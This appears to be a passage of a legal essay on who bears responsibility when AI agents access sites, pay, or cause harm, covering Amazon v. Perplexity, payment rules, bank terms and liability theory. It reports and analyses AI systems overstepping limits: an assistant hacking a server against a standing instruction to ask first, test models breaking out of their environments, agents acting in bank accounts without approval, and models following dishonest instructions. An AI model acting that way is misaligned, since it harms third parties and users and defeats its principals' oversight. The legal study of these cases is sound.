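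Wu's test comes close to asking who initiated the access, and it gives sensible results in most cases. It is harder to apply when one action serves two purposes. If the assistant buys Ana's kettle from seller B because the provider earns a commission there, the purchase fulfills her errand but also serves the provider. Wu also moves quickly from whose errand it was to whose permission counts. He argues that Amazon's block only limited which software a customer may use, since her password still worked. But the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether only technical barriers count or contractual limits do too, and Amazon's block was at least partly technical.

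Sometimes nobody intends the access. Suppose Ana asks for the cheapest kettle anywhere online, and the assistant looks in her Amazon account because she is logged in. On the panel's view, she accessed Amazon with a tool. But she never decided to, so she may not have accessed it intentionally, and the CFAA requires intent. Nobody at Perplexity decided to access it either. Techdirt discusses a similar problem in an OpenAI test, where an AI system broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the test, so there was no customer to attribute the access to, but no person had chosen to break in.

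### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Amazon argued that the panel had reviewed the injunction under the wrong standard and that such a ruling shouldn't "occupy the field" while there was so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

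Amazon then filed a new complaint in the district court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, the accusation concerns the fact on which the panel based its decision.

Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. The appeal ruling doesn't obviously protect Perplexity against that claim. If its employees used Amazon for the company's purposes, they were the users, and "whoever" includes companies.

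The judge has since dismissed part of the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (1 December 2026). If the assistant contacts Amazon differently on those devices, a customer who sends the same request from a laptop and a phone could be the one accessing Amazon on the laptop but not on the phone.

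### What this leaves with the user

If Ana is the one who accesses Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its rules. The panel noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Techdirt concludes that the ruling shifts liability rather than removing it, and that a platform that wants to keep AI systems out now knows whom to pursue.

The criminal risk to Ana looks small. She has a valid login, and after *Van Buren* her choice of software looks more like a breach of the site's rules of use than a break-in. The panel also doubted that Congress meant to criminalize people like her.

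A claim for breach of contract is more realistic. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse. People who sent it to shop there saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed." If courts took the panel's view of who accesses a website, Ana could hardly argue that Meta, rather than she, had accessed Amazon. But the panel interpreted only the two computer statutes, so a court interpreting Amazon's terms could decide differently.

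Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use AI systems in breach of those terms, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed the account of anyone using Perplexity's assistant. Techdirt suspects that fear of a public backlash may be the only thing stopping a company like Amazon from going after its users.

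## Who is bound when an AI system buys or pays for something its user did not want?

Ana tells her assistant to buy a kettle for no more than $40. It misreads her message, with no hidden text involved, and buys one for $95. Nobody authorized that price, but the money has left her account and the kettle is on its way. She could ask her bank to return the money under payment law, or tell the shop that she never agreed to the purchase under contract law. The rules differ, so she could win one dispute and lose the other.

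### The US rule for bank accounts

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases, and limits what a consumer can lose through an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes the definition, and three of its conditions match the questions of initiation, entitlement and possession quite closely. Someone other than the consumer must have initiated the transfer. That person must have lacked actual authority to do so. The consumer must not have given that person the "access device", unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorized.

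To "initiate" a transfer seems to mean setting it off, willingly or not. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), part of the US consumer finance agency's official commentary, describes a robber forcing someone to "initiate" a withdrawal at a cash machine. The withdrawal counts as unauthorized even though the victim pressed the buttons. How a person came to possess an access device matters as well as whether they have it. An access device can be a card, a PIN or another means of making transfers, and the bank Wells Fargo includes a username and password in its own definition.

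The definition also requires that the consumer received no benefit from the transfer, a condition unrelated to the three questions. This could defeat Ana's claim immediately, since she is getting a kettle. An overpriced kettle that she sends back unopened may not count as a benefit, but the definition doesn't settle that.

Giving someone an access device, such as a debit card, can make a consumer liable even for spending she did not authorize. Suppose Ana lends Ben her debit card and tells him to spend at most $40, and he spends $95. The CFPB commentary makes her liable for the full amount, because she gave him the card and some authority to use it, and hadn't told the bank to stop him. If a thief had taken the card and spent the same amount, she would lose at most $50, provided she reported the theft within two business days of learning of it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized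 transfers* (2026) sets a limit of $500 for late reports, though she can lose more if she leaves an unauthorized transfer on a statement unreported for over 60 days.

It makes sense for Ana to bear the loss. The bank can't know what she told Ben, while she chose him and could have given him $40 in cash instead or ended his access with a phone call. If private limits bound the bank, it would have to refund purchases based on conversations it never heard, and some customers would invent those conversations. But none of this shows that Ana authorized Ben to spend $95.

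Hidden text is harder to fit into these rules. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who initiated it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. If a seller's hidden text makes Ana's assistant buy a warranty, the seller never gets the device. The assistant has it, with her consent, and uses it for the seller's purposes. Ana would have a better case if the text made the assistant reveal her card number and the seller used it, although the seller would have tricked her software and not her.

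### Is an assistant a "person"?

The rule about Ben applies to a "person", which the copy of the regulation on Lexaris defines as a natural person or an organization. A provider is an organization, but a model is neither. So a court applying the definition to Ana's $95 payment would have to decide who initiated the payment.

If the assistant is Ana's tool, she initiated the payment herself. No other person initiated it, so it can't be unauthorized, and she bears the whole $95. The Ninth Circuit panel in Amazon's case against Perplexity reasoned similarly about access to computers. But the rule that lets Ana end her liability by notifying the bank also concerns transfers by another person. On this view, she might have no clear protection if the assistant kept spending after she had told the bank to refuse its payments.

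If she had given the provider her card number or a login session and the provider initiated the payment, she would be liable until she notified the bank, as with Ben.

The provider might also have initiated the payment without receiving the access device, because the session stayed in her browser. The payment could then be unauthorized, and she could get most or all of her money back. This reading helps her the most but is the hardest to defend. A court could say that letting a company steer an open session counts as furnishing the access device, or that a company that only sends instructions to her browser hasn't initiated the payment.

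A legal overview on Mondaq treats the dispute between customer and bank as largely settled, on the ground that people who hand over their credentials, whether to a human or an AI system, are responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious. Although the association represents retail banks, which would gain from a settled rule, it describes the application of existing law as uncertain and says only that consumers "may" be liable. That caution seems justified because the answer depends on a definition written for people and organizations. In practice, though, Ana pays under most readings.

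### Credit cards, wire transfers and the EU

Under US law, a credit card payment can be authorized even if the person who initiated it lacked actual authority. According to Mondaq, implied or apparent authority is enough. Implied authority covers whatever the task normally requires. Apparent authority exists when something the cardholder said or did leads someone to reasonably believe that the person initiating the payment has authority.

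In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*, a 1991 US appeals court decision, a company let a pilot charge fuel to its card for flights that weren't charters, and he charged about $89,000 for charter flights. The court held that the company had to pay because the fuel sellers couldn't tell one kind of flight from the other, which gave the pilot apparent authority. Ana's shop can't see her $40 limit either, so if a court were willing to treat an assistant like the pilot, the $95 charge would be authorized in this sense.

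A credit card gives her another remedy, because US law lets a cardholder dispute a purchase of goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If the kettle matches its description, she can't easily claim that it isn't as agreed, but she can refuse to accept it. Mondaq notes that the merchant usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the card networks also promise that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorized transactions, but that doesn't help with a purchase that counts as authorized. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI systems.

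Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. The bank and the customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password followed by a code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. The customer can avoid being bound by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its systems. That would be difficult if the customer's own AI assistant sent the order from the customer's session.

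EU law puts more weight on consent than US law does. Under the Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), as quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA), a payment without the payer's consent is unauthorized. If a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Even then, according to the text on Lawplayer, the recorded use of a card or login is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. A US bank also has to show that a disputed transfer was authorized, but it can often do so by showing that the customer furnished the access device.

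PSD2 lets the customer and the bank agree on how the customer gives consent, so the bank might argue that entering a code was the agreed method and that the assistant entered one. If Ana approved the payment on her phone with the amount displayed, she consented to $95, whatever she had told the assistant. If the assistant completed every step alone, the bank might argue instead that Ana was grossly negligent in giving the assistant her login, but the bank would need evidence for that.

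The EU is replacing PSD2. Negotiators' agreed texts came out on 23 April 2026, and Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) expected formal adoption by early summer. But Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that a 21-month transition period follows the package's entry into force, so PSD2 still covers purchases made in 2026.

The same mistake would probably turn out as follows, assuming that Ana lets the provider keep her payment details, the assistant pays without showing her the total, and she complains only afterwards:

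| How the assistant paid $95 | What matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| From a US bank account or debit card | Whether she furnished the means of paying and had told the bank to stop | She bears $95. |
| With a US credit card | Whether the assistant appeared to have authority | She probably owes $95, unless she refuses the kettle and wins the dispute. Without apparent authority or a benefit to her, she owes at most $50. |
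| By wire transfer in the US | Whether the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith | The payment binds her. |
| From an account in the EU (the same sum in euros) | Whether she consented in the agreed way | The bank has to refund her unless it can show consent, fraud or gross negligence. |

None of these regimes simply holds Ana to $40 and returns the other $55. Her limit can help show that she didn't authorize the payment, but it doesn't cap her losses.

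### Has she bought the kettle?

Even if the bank refuses a refund, Ana may have no contract with the shop, in which case the shop would owe her the money when she returns the kettle.

The assistant had no actual authority to spend $95, if software can have authority at all, because her instruction ruled it out. The limits are less clear when an instruction leaves something out. In an example on Mondaq, an AI system books a connecting flight that meets every condition the passenger set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable connection was an implicit condition. That argument seems good against the provider, because a human travel agent would probably have understood the condition. It is weaker against the airline, which sold a valid ticket and may never have seen the request.

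Apparent authority protects sellers in that position. It has to come from something Ana did, so her assistant can't create it by telling the shop that she approved $95. But if she registers the assistant with the shop as her own and sets no visible limit, the shop can reasonably believe the assistant may buy a $95 kettle. The shop can't reasonably believe this if the assistant presents a signed mandate with a $40 limit.

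More often, the shop sees only Ana's session and doesn't know an assistant is involved. Apparent authority doesn't strictly apply then, because the shop thinks it is dealing with Ana herself. The result may still be the same, because courts generally judge agreement by how a person's conduct reasonably appears to the other side. A thief's order would also look like Ana's, but she did nothing to create that appearance, whereas she chose to let the assistant place orders in her name.

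Shops can also specify in their terms who is bound. Target has changed its customer agreement to treat purchases by AI systems as authorized by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

Even if the order didn't bind Ana at first, she can make it binding by ratifying it, which means accepting afterwards what someone did for her without authority. She can do this by telling the shop she'll keep the kettle, or by using it every morning once she knows the price. If she makes tea before seeing the receipt, she hasn't ratified the purchase yet, because ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. She also has to accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the kettle and offer $40 for it.

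Ratification is retroactive, so the law treats the order as though Ana had authorized it from the start. But she still didn't initiate the $95 purchase. The assistant bought the kettle on Monday at a price nobody had told it to pay, and nothing she does on Thursday can change that. So the law can bind Ana to an order without implying that she initiated it.

### Contracts made by programs

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and nearly every US state has adopted it. Under Section 14, programs can form a contract between their users even if nobody was aware of what the programs did or of the resulting terms. Ana therefore can't get out of the contract just because she never saw the checkout page.

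Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. Under the official comment, which calls software a tool, the acts of a person's software count as that person's acts. The effect of the record still depends on the context and on any agreement between the parties, so the order could be attributed to Ana without binding her.

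Section 10 gives individuals a limited right to undo a mistake made in dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the error, return what they received and not have benefited from it. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page could use this right.

Ana would find it harder, because section 10 refers to an error by the individual and her assistant made this one. On a strict reading, the assistant's click would be her act when it binds her but not when she wants to correct it, which seems unfair. A court could avoid this by treating the assistant's mistake as hers too. She would still lose if the shop had displayed the price and asked for confirmation, because the assistant would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

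In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries may enact. Under it, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the result was unexpected. A separate provision bars the other party from relying on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

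Under that model, the $95 order would be Ana's and would probably bind her, since $95 is an ordinary price for a kettle and the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake. A seller who hid text to make her assistant pay $95 probably could not hold her to the order, because he knew she didn't expect it.

The other side's knowledge was also the main difficulty in *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by computer program. In 2017, an oversight at Quoine stopped the exchange from receiving outside market prices. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had built in for such a case, and sold ether to other customers at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

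Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 couldn't profit from a mistake it knew about. But the programs had made the trades with no one at B2C2 watching. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and so looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had set the price as a precaution and hadn't known or suspected that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable person would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a person would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

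The majority's approach suits a program whose author chose the price, but it doesn't work well when both sides use language models. Suppose Ana's assistant tells a seller's sales assistant that it can spend $40 and, in the next message, accepts a $95 kettle. No employee of the seller reads the conversation, and the engineers who built the sales assistant have never heard of Ana. If only their knowledge counts, the seller knew nothing of the mistake. Lord Mance's question works better here, because anyone who read the two messages would realize there had been a mistake. The court also wouldn't have to decide whether a model knows anything.

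### AI systems in US bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that AI systems were operating in customers' accounts at major US banks. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* explains that most were following instructions from customers who had shared their passwords. Some evidence also suggested that AI systems had acted without approval, for example by sending a bank a complaint without asking the account holder. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* notes that this evidence came from unnamed people at the banks, and Morgan Stanley told CBS News that it had seen no unauthorized AI activity. The reports establish that people share their credentials with AI systems, but provide much less evidence of how often the systems exceed their instructions.

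Several banks had already announced restrictions by then. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), JPMorgan Chase and Citi said they don't let outside AI systems log in as customers, and Charles Schwab said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money. All three still allow, or are developing, read-only software connections to account information. The banks' stated concern is security, since they can't tell an AI system with a customer's password from the customer. But banks also stand to lose cheap deposits if such systems move money to accounts that pay more interest, a loss one estimate put at $47 billion a year.

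Banks have also changed what their contracts treat as authorized. Under the online agreement that Citi (2026) updated in November, if a customer gives an outside AI system access, Citi will consider whatever the system does "as authorized by You", even if it conflicts with the customer's prompts. Citi accepts no duty to investigate. Ana's message with the $40 limit would therefore make no difference, even though it is the best evidence of what she initiated. Citi's clause on systems that exceed their authority does have an exception where applicable law provides otherwise.

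That exception matters because a bank can't contract out of Regulation E. Under the rules in the eCFR, an agreement can reduce a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers, but federal law doesn't let the consumer waive the protection. Citi's agreement also treats anything done with credentials that leak from the AI system to someone else as authorized. If a hacker steals Ana's password from the provider and empties her account, he has no authority and she didn't give him the password, so Regulation E would seem to protect her whatever she agreed to. The clause on exceeding instructions is easier to defend because it mostly repeats the rule about Ben.

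Wells Fargo already applied a similar rule to people whom a customer let into an account. The May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated their transactions as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend". But the bank also let customers limit those people's access, for example to viewing balances. An assistant with Ana's own password has no such limits. Under the terms that took effect on 24 November, summarized in Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as though they came directly from the customer.

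According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, the new terms also require customers to withdraw an AI system's permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. Regulation E requires less of a consumer. She can notify her bank by phone that a person's transfers are no longer authorized, and after that, having given that person the access device no longer counts against her. Realtid also reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked about a customer who can prove she told an AI system to stop, but it carried on by itself. The customer should be protected if the system counts as a person and the bank has had notice, but she may not be if the system is only her tool.

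The same bank can also treat an AI system's access as unauthorized and its payments as authorized. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use*, using an AI system designed to get around the bank's restrictions is unauthorized. Yet under a new agreement that National Law Review dates to January 2027, a customer who gives an AI system access authorizes everything it does. Both terms can apply to one payment, because the first concerns Chase's permission to use its computers and the second concerns the customer's permission to spend her money. But if she never approved the amount, the payment is authorized only under the terms of the contract.

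Some companies instead limit the damage in advance. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Robinhood's accounts for AI systems keep the money separate, set limits and include a way to shut the system off, though the customer still bears the risk. Ana could have done something similar by giving her assistant a separate account with $40 and no overdraft. The $95 payment would then have failed, however the assistant read her message.

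## Who answers for the harm once the act has been attributed?

Under the payment rules, Ana can have to pay for a $95 kettle that she never told anyone to buy. That may be hard on her, but it is consistent, because whose act the purchase was and who must answer for it are different questions.

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). Conduct is attributable to someone if it expresses their values or aims, so that others can judge them by it. Someone is accountable for conduct if others may demand something for it, such as an apology or payment. Watson mentions a person who picks a dull, secure job over a riskier and more rewarding one. We might call the choice cowardly, and it is certainly the person's own, but nobody else may demand anything for it. Holding people to account can burden them heavily, so Watson thinks it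 has to be fair, which depends partly on whether they had a reasonable chance to avoid what they did.

Watson's notion of attributability requires more than Davidson's test of whose act something was. Spilling coffee in the belief that it is tea counts as the person's act under Davidson's test, but it reveals little about their values. Under either notion, showing that the person is accountable takes a further argument.

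People sometimes have to answer for things they didn't do, as a dog's owner does when the dog breaks a vase. They can also be blameless for something they did. Suppose Ben assures Ana that he has copies of the photos in a folder they share, so she tells her assistant to delete it, but Ben had copied the wrong folder. Deleting the photos was Ana's act and she meant to do it, but Ben can hardly blame her. Someone with an excuse may still have duties, though. A person who takes the wrong umbrella home by mistake still has to give it back.

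### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody is responsible, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator controls what the machine does once it has learned. Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined one that decides to bomb soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it couldn't control its choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

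We can combine and extend their reasoning as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person controls it at the time.
2. Controlling a machine requires being able to predict or steer its particular actions.
3. Nobody can predict or steer everything that a learning machine does.
4. The machine can't be responsible for its actions either.
5. It is fair to make people answer for a harm only if they are responsible for it.

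So for some harms, it would be unfair to make anyone answer. Matthias and Sparrow focused mainly on the first four premises, and the fifth extends the argument from blame to compensation. The lack of a culprit is more troubling here than when lightning burns down a barn, because people built the machine and used it for their own benefit.

One can deny the first premise by tracing the harm to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but could have decided not to drink before driving. Likewise, someone chose to release the AI system, and someone chose to give it a credential. But tracing usually requires that the person could foresee, when making the earlier choice, roughly what might go wrong.

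In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven deny the second premise. They think people can control a system without steering each action if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person in its design or operation who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. An assistant that drops a purchase when the price goes above Ana's limit is tracking one of her reasons, even if nobody predicted the price.

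Liability without fault is inconsistent with the fifth premise. A party can be required to pay even when nobody is to blame, for example because it profits from the activity or can most easily insure against the loss.

Few people dispute the fourth premise in practice. Even if a model can be an agent, it has no money, and a court can't do much to it. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

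### The assistant that hacked a server to book a class

A worked case from Singapore is a good test of these replies. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarizes discussions that the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened among more than 20 members of its legal community. In the case, a user asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her personal and card details are in a document on a cloud company's servers. She has told the assistant to ask her before any high-impact action.

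At midnight the servers are down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into them. This prolongs the outage and exposes the data of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack high-impact and would normally have asked the user first, but the user was asleep and the class might have filled up.

No person decided that a hack would happen, though the model may have. The hack is hard to trace to the user's earlier choices, because she gave a harmless instruction and added a sensible safeguard. She could have stayed up to watch the assistant, but then she would have gained little by having it book the class. The provider is a better candidate to answer for the harm because it put an assistant with these abilities on the market.

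How far harm can be traced back to the provider depends on what the provider had to foresee. In negligence law, a defendant generally must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but need not have been able to foresee how it came about. IMDA gives the example of a company that uses an AI system for trading, which may not foresee that the system will steal from other people's accounts but can foresee that it may cause financial losses. Some members of the group thought this was enough to cover many unexpected actions. In the class case, though, hacking a server was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from everyday errands.

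Other members suggested that everyone who develops or uses AI systems accepts the risk of unpredictable behavior, because everyone knows about it. This argument makes responsibility too easy to establish. If knowing that something unforeseen may happen were enough, the sleeping user would be as responsible as the provider for the hack, and for anything else the assistant might do.

What counts as foreseeable also changes. The Singapore paper came out in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). In the same article, Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. The owner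 didn't intend the harm but knew the tiger could cause it. A provider that released the midnight assistant today could hardly say that its act was unforeseeable, although its customer still might. Tracing is therefore harder for the victims of the first incident of a kind than for later victims.

The diagnosis is different under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. The assistant failed the tracking condition because it responded to the user's wish to get into the class but not to her reason for wanting it to ask first, and it gave no weight to the cloud company's interests. It may also have failed the tracing condition, if nobody at the provider understood that it might do this. In that case it was not under meaningful human control, and the responsibility gap is real. Their account is more useful for deciding whether to release a system than for deciding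 who pays afterwards, though failing to meet the conditions might itself be a fault.

Liability without fault deals directly with the victims' losses. One precedent is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The case's rule makes landowners liable for the escape of dangerous things they bring onto their land, even if they weren't careless. Some of the Singapore group found this a useful analogy for an AI system's unexpected behaviour, while others hesitated to call such systems dangerous. The group also considered letting victims claim from any of several companies, which would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

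The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* objects that if careful and careless companies are equally liable, they lose the incentive to test. But a company that tests its assistant properly should cause fewer accidents and so pay fewer claims. The objection is stronger for users, who might be less careful if someone else always paid.

A more serious worry is how much a company might owe, since harm from a single hack can spread to people several steps away. The Singapore group discussed capping the amount, or limiting liability to victims one or two steps away. The panel that Keith reports on considered compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes, modelled on the US law for nuclear accidents.

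Without such a rule, the victims would have to prove negligence. The group started from what each party controlled and what it could reasonably have done:

- The model's developer could have trained it to follow users' instructions and disclosed where the training fell short.
- The provider could have tested how the assistant behaved under pressure and required approval for some operations.
- The supplier of the browser tool had less to answer for, since the tool had correctly carried out the operations the model selected.
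- The user could have monitored the assistant, but the group doubted how much monitoring to expect from a "reasonable non-technical user".

This approach follows possession in a broad sense, because it asks who could have prevented or stopped the hack. It doesn't guarantee an answer, because the provider may be too remote from the cloud company to owe it a duty of care, and the group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone had been reasonably careful.

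Where an AI system does what its instructions say, the Singapore paper instead assigns responsibility by initiation. The law can then "look through" the system to the intention of whoever gave the instructions. This leaves open how to treat people who deliberately avoid saying what they want.

### Leaving the wrongful step unsaid

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied such people in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, whether or not it was true.

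Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to report for them. Of those using a machine, some wrote rules for what to report for each roll, some chose honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest examples for it to learn from, and some set its goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules, about half when they chose training examples, and only 12–16% when they set a goal.

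The differences between the three methods are the most informative result. All three groups used a machine, but people requested more cheating when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. The same pattern appeared when participants could choose whether to delegate.

In this task, the people who chose maximum profit seem to have initiated the lies. The only way to earn more than the die allowed was to misreport it, so anyone who set the goal to maximum profit chose false reports, much as someone who wrote "if the die shows 1, report 6" did. Anscombe's pumper could at least say that poisoning people played no part in his purpose, but these participants could not say the same of the false reports, because that was how they got their money.

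Ordinary instructions are harder to judge because there is usually an honest way to carry them out. A user who tells an assistant to get her into a class "whatever it takes" may only mean that it should refresh the page every second. If she knows that it hacked a server the last time she wrote this, she has a much weaker excuse. Criminal law often treats people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as though they knew. The same idea would help here, since a rule based only on the user's words would reward people for being vague.

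But a vague instruction isn't by itself evidence of bad intent. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. That user didn't set a price limit, but did nothing wrongful.

In other studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for a language model. They didn't consistently ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people. But people carried out requests for complete dishonesty roughly 25–40% of the time, and the models roughly 60–95%. An explicit prohibition that named the particular kind of cheating reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models, such as GPT-4, are old by now, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants, but replacing a human clerk with software can still remove someone who might have refused.

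### Crimes without a guilty mind

Under criminal law's long-standing doctrine of the innocent agent, a person who gets an unwitting adult or a young child to carry out a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, saying it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but her young son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison hadn't reached the baby in the way she planned.

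The doctrine attributes the act to whoever initiated it. That would include someone who used an AI system to empty a stranger's bank account, whether the system was more like the child or the bottle. But the doctrine applies only when there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that a crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. In the class case there was a break-in, but no person had the required state of mind.

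Another Mondaq article, *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter*, describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tries to save money by having an AI system choose billing codes and send invoices. The system then starts choosing codes that pay the hospital too much. Prosecutors would have trouble proving fraud without evidence that someone at the hospital knew about or intended this, though the insurers would lose the same amount either way.

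The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing in September that requirements to prove intent, written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He favoured strict liability for developers. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points out that the hacking statute at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity contains a recklessness standard. A company that switched off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to the internet might meet that standard, but it applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

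Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to change this. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed it on 9 November. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an AI system that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that their system could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

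It makes more sense to ask whether the user was reckless than whether the software was, since it would be odd if prosecutors had to show that software had consciously disregarded a risk. Hawley had earlier described the target as users who deploy these systems recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

Developers' liability depends mostly on possession, since they would answer for failing to block something they were able to block. Operators' liability begins with initiating the run, not the hack. An operator who starts a run with good reason to expect a break-in would be liable even without having decided that one would happen. Entitlement determines whether there was an offence at all, but not which of the people behind the AI system should answer for it.

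The sleeping user would probably not be responsible for the harm, since she had no reason to expect a hack and had told the assistant to ask first. The provider's responsibility would depend on what it knew about the model, which is also where tracing led.

### Who pays

A civil court or tribunal can order payment without finding a guilty mind. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", as the Business Times recounts, and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded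 Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

The decision in *Moffatt* doesn't follow initiation, because nobody at Air Canada had decided that the chatbot would offer a late discount. It is closer to possession, because the airline ran the website and could have corrected what was on it. Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. But the case was about a company's own chatbot misleading a customer. If Ana's assistant misleads a shop, Ana is using the assistant but the provider is the one able to correct it, and *Moffatt* doesn't establish which of them should pay.

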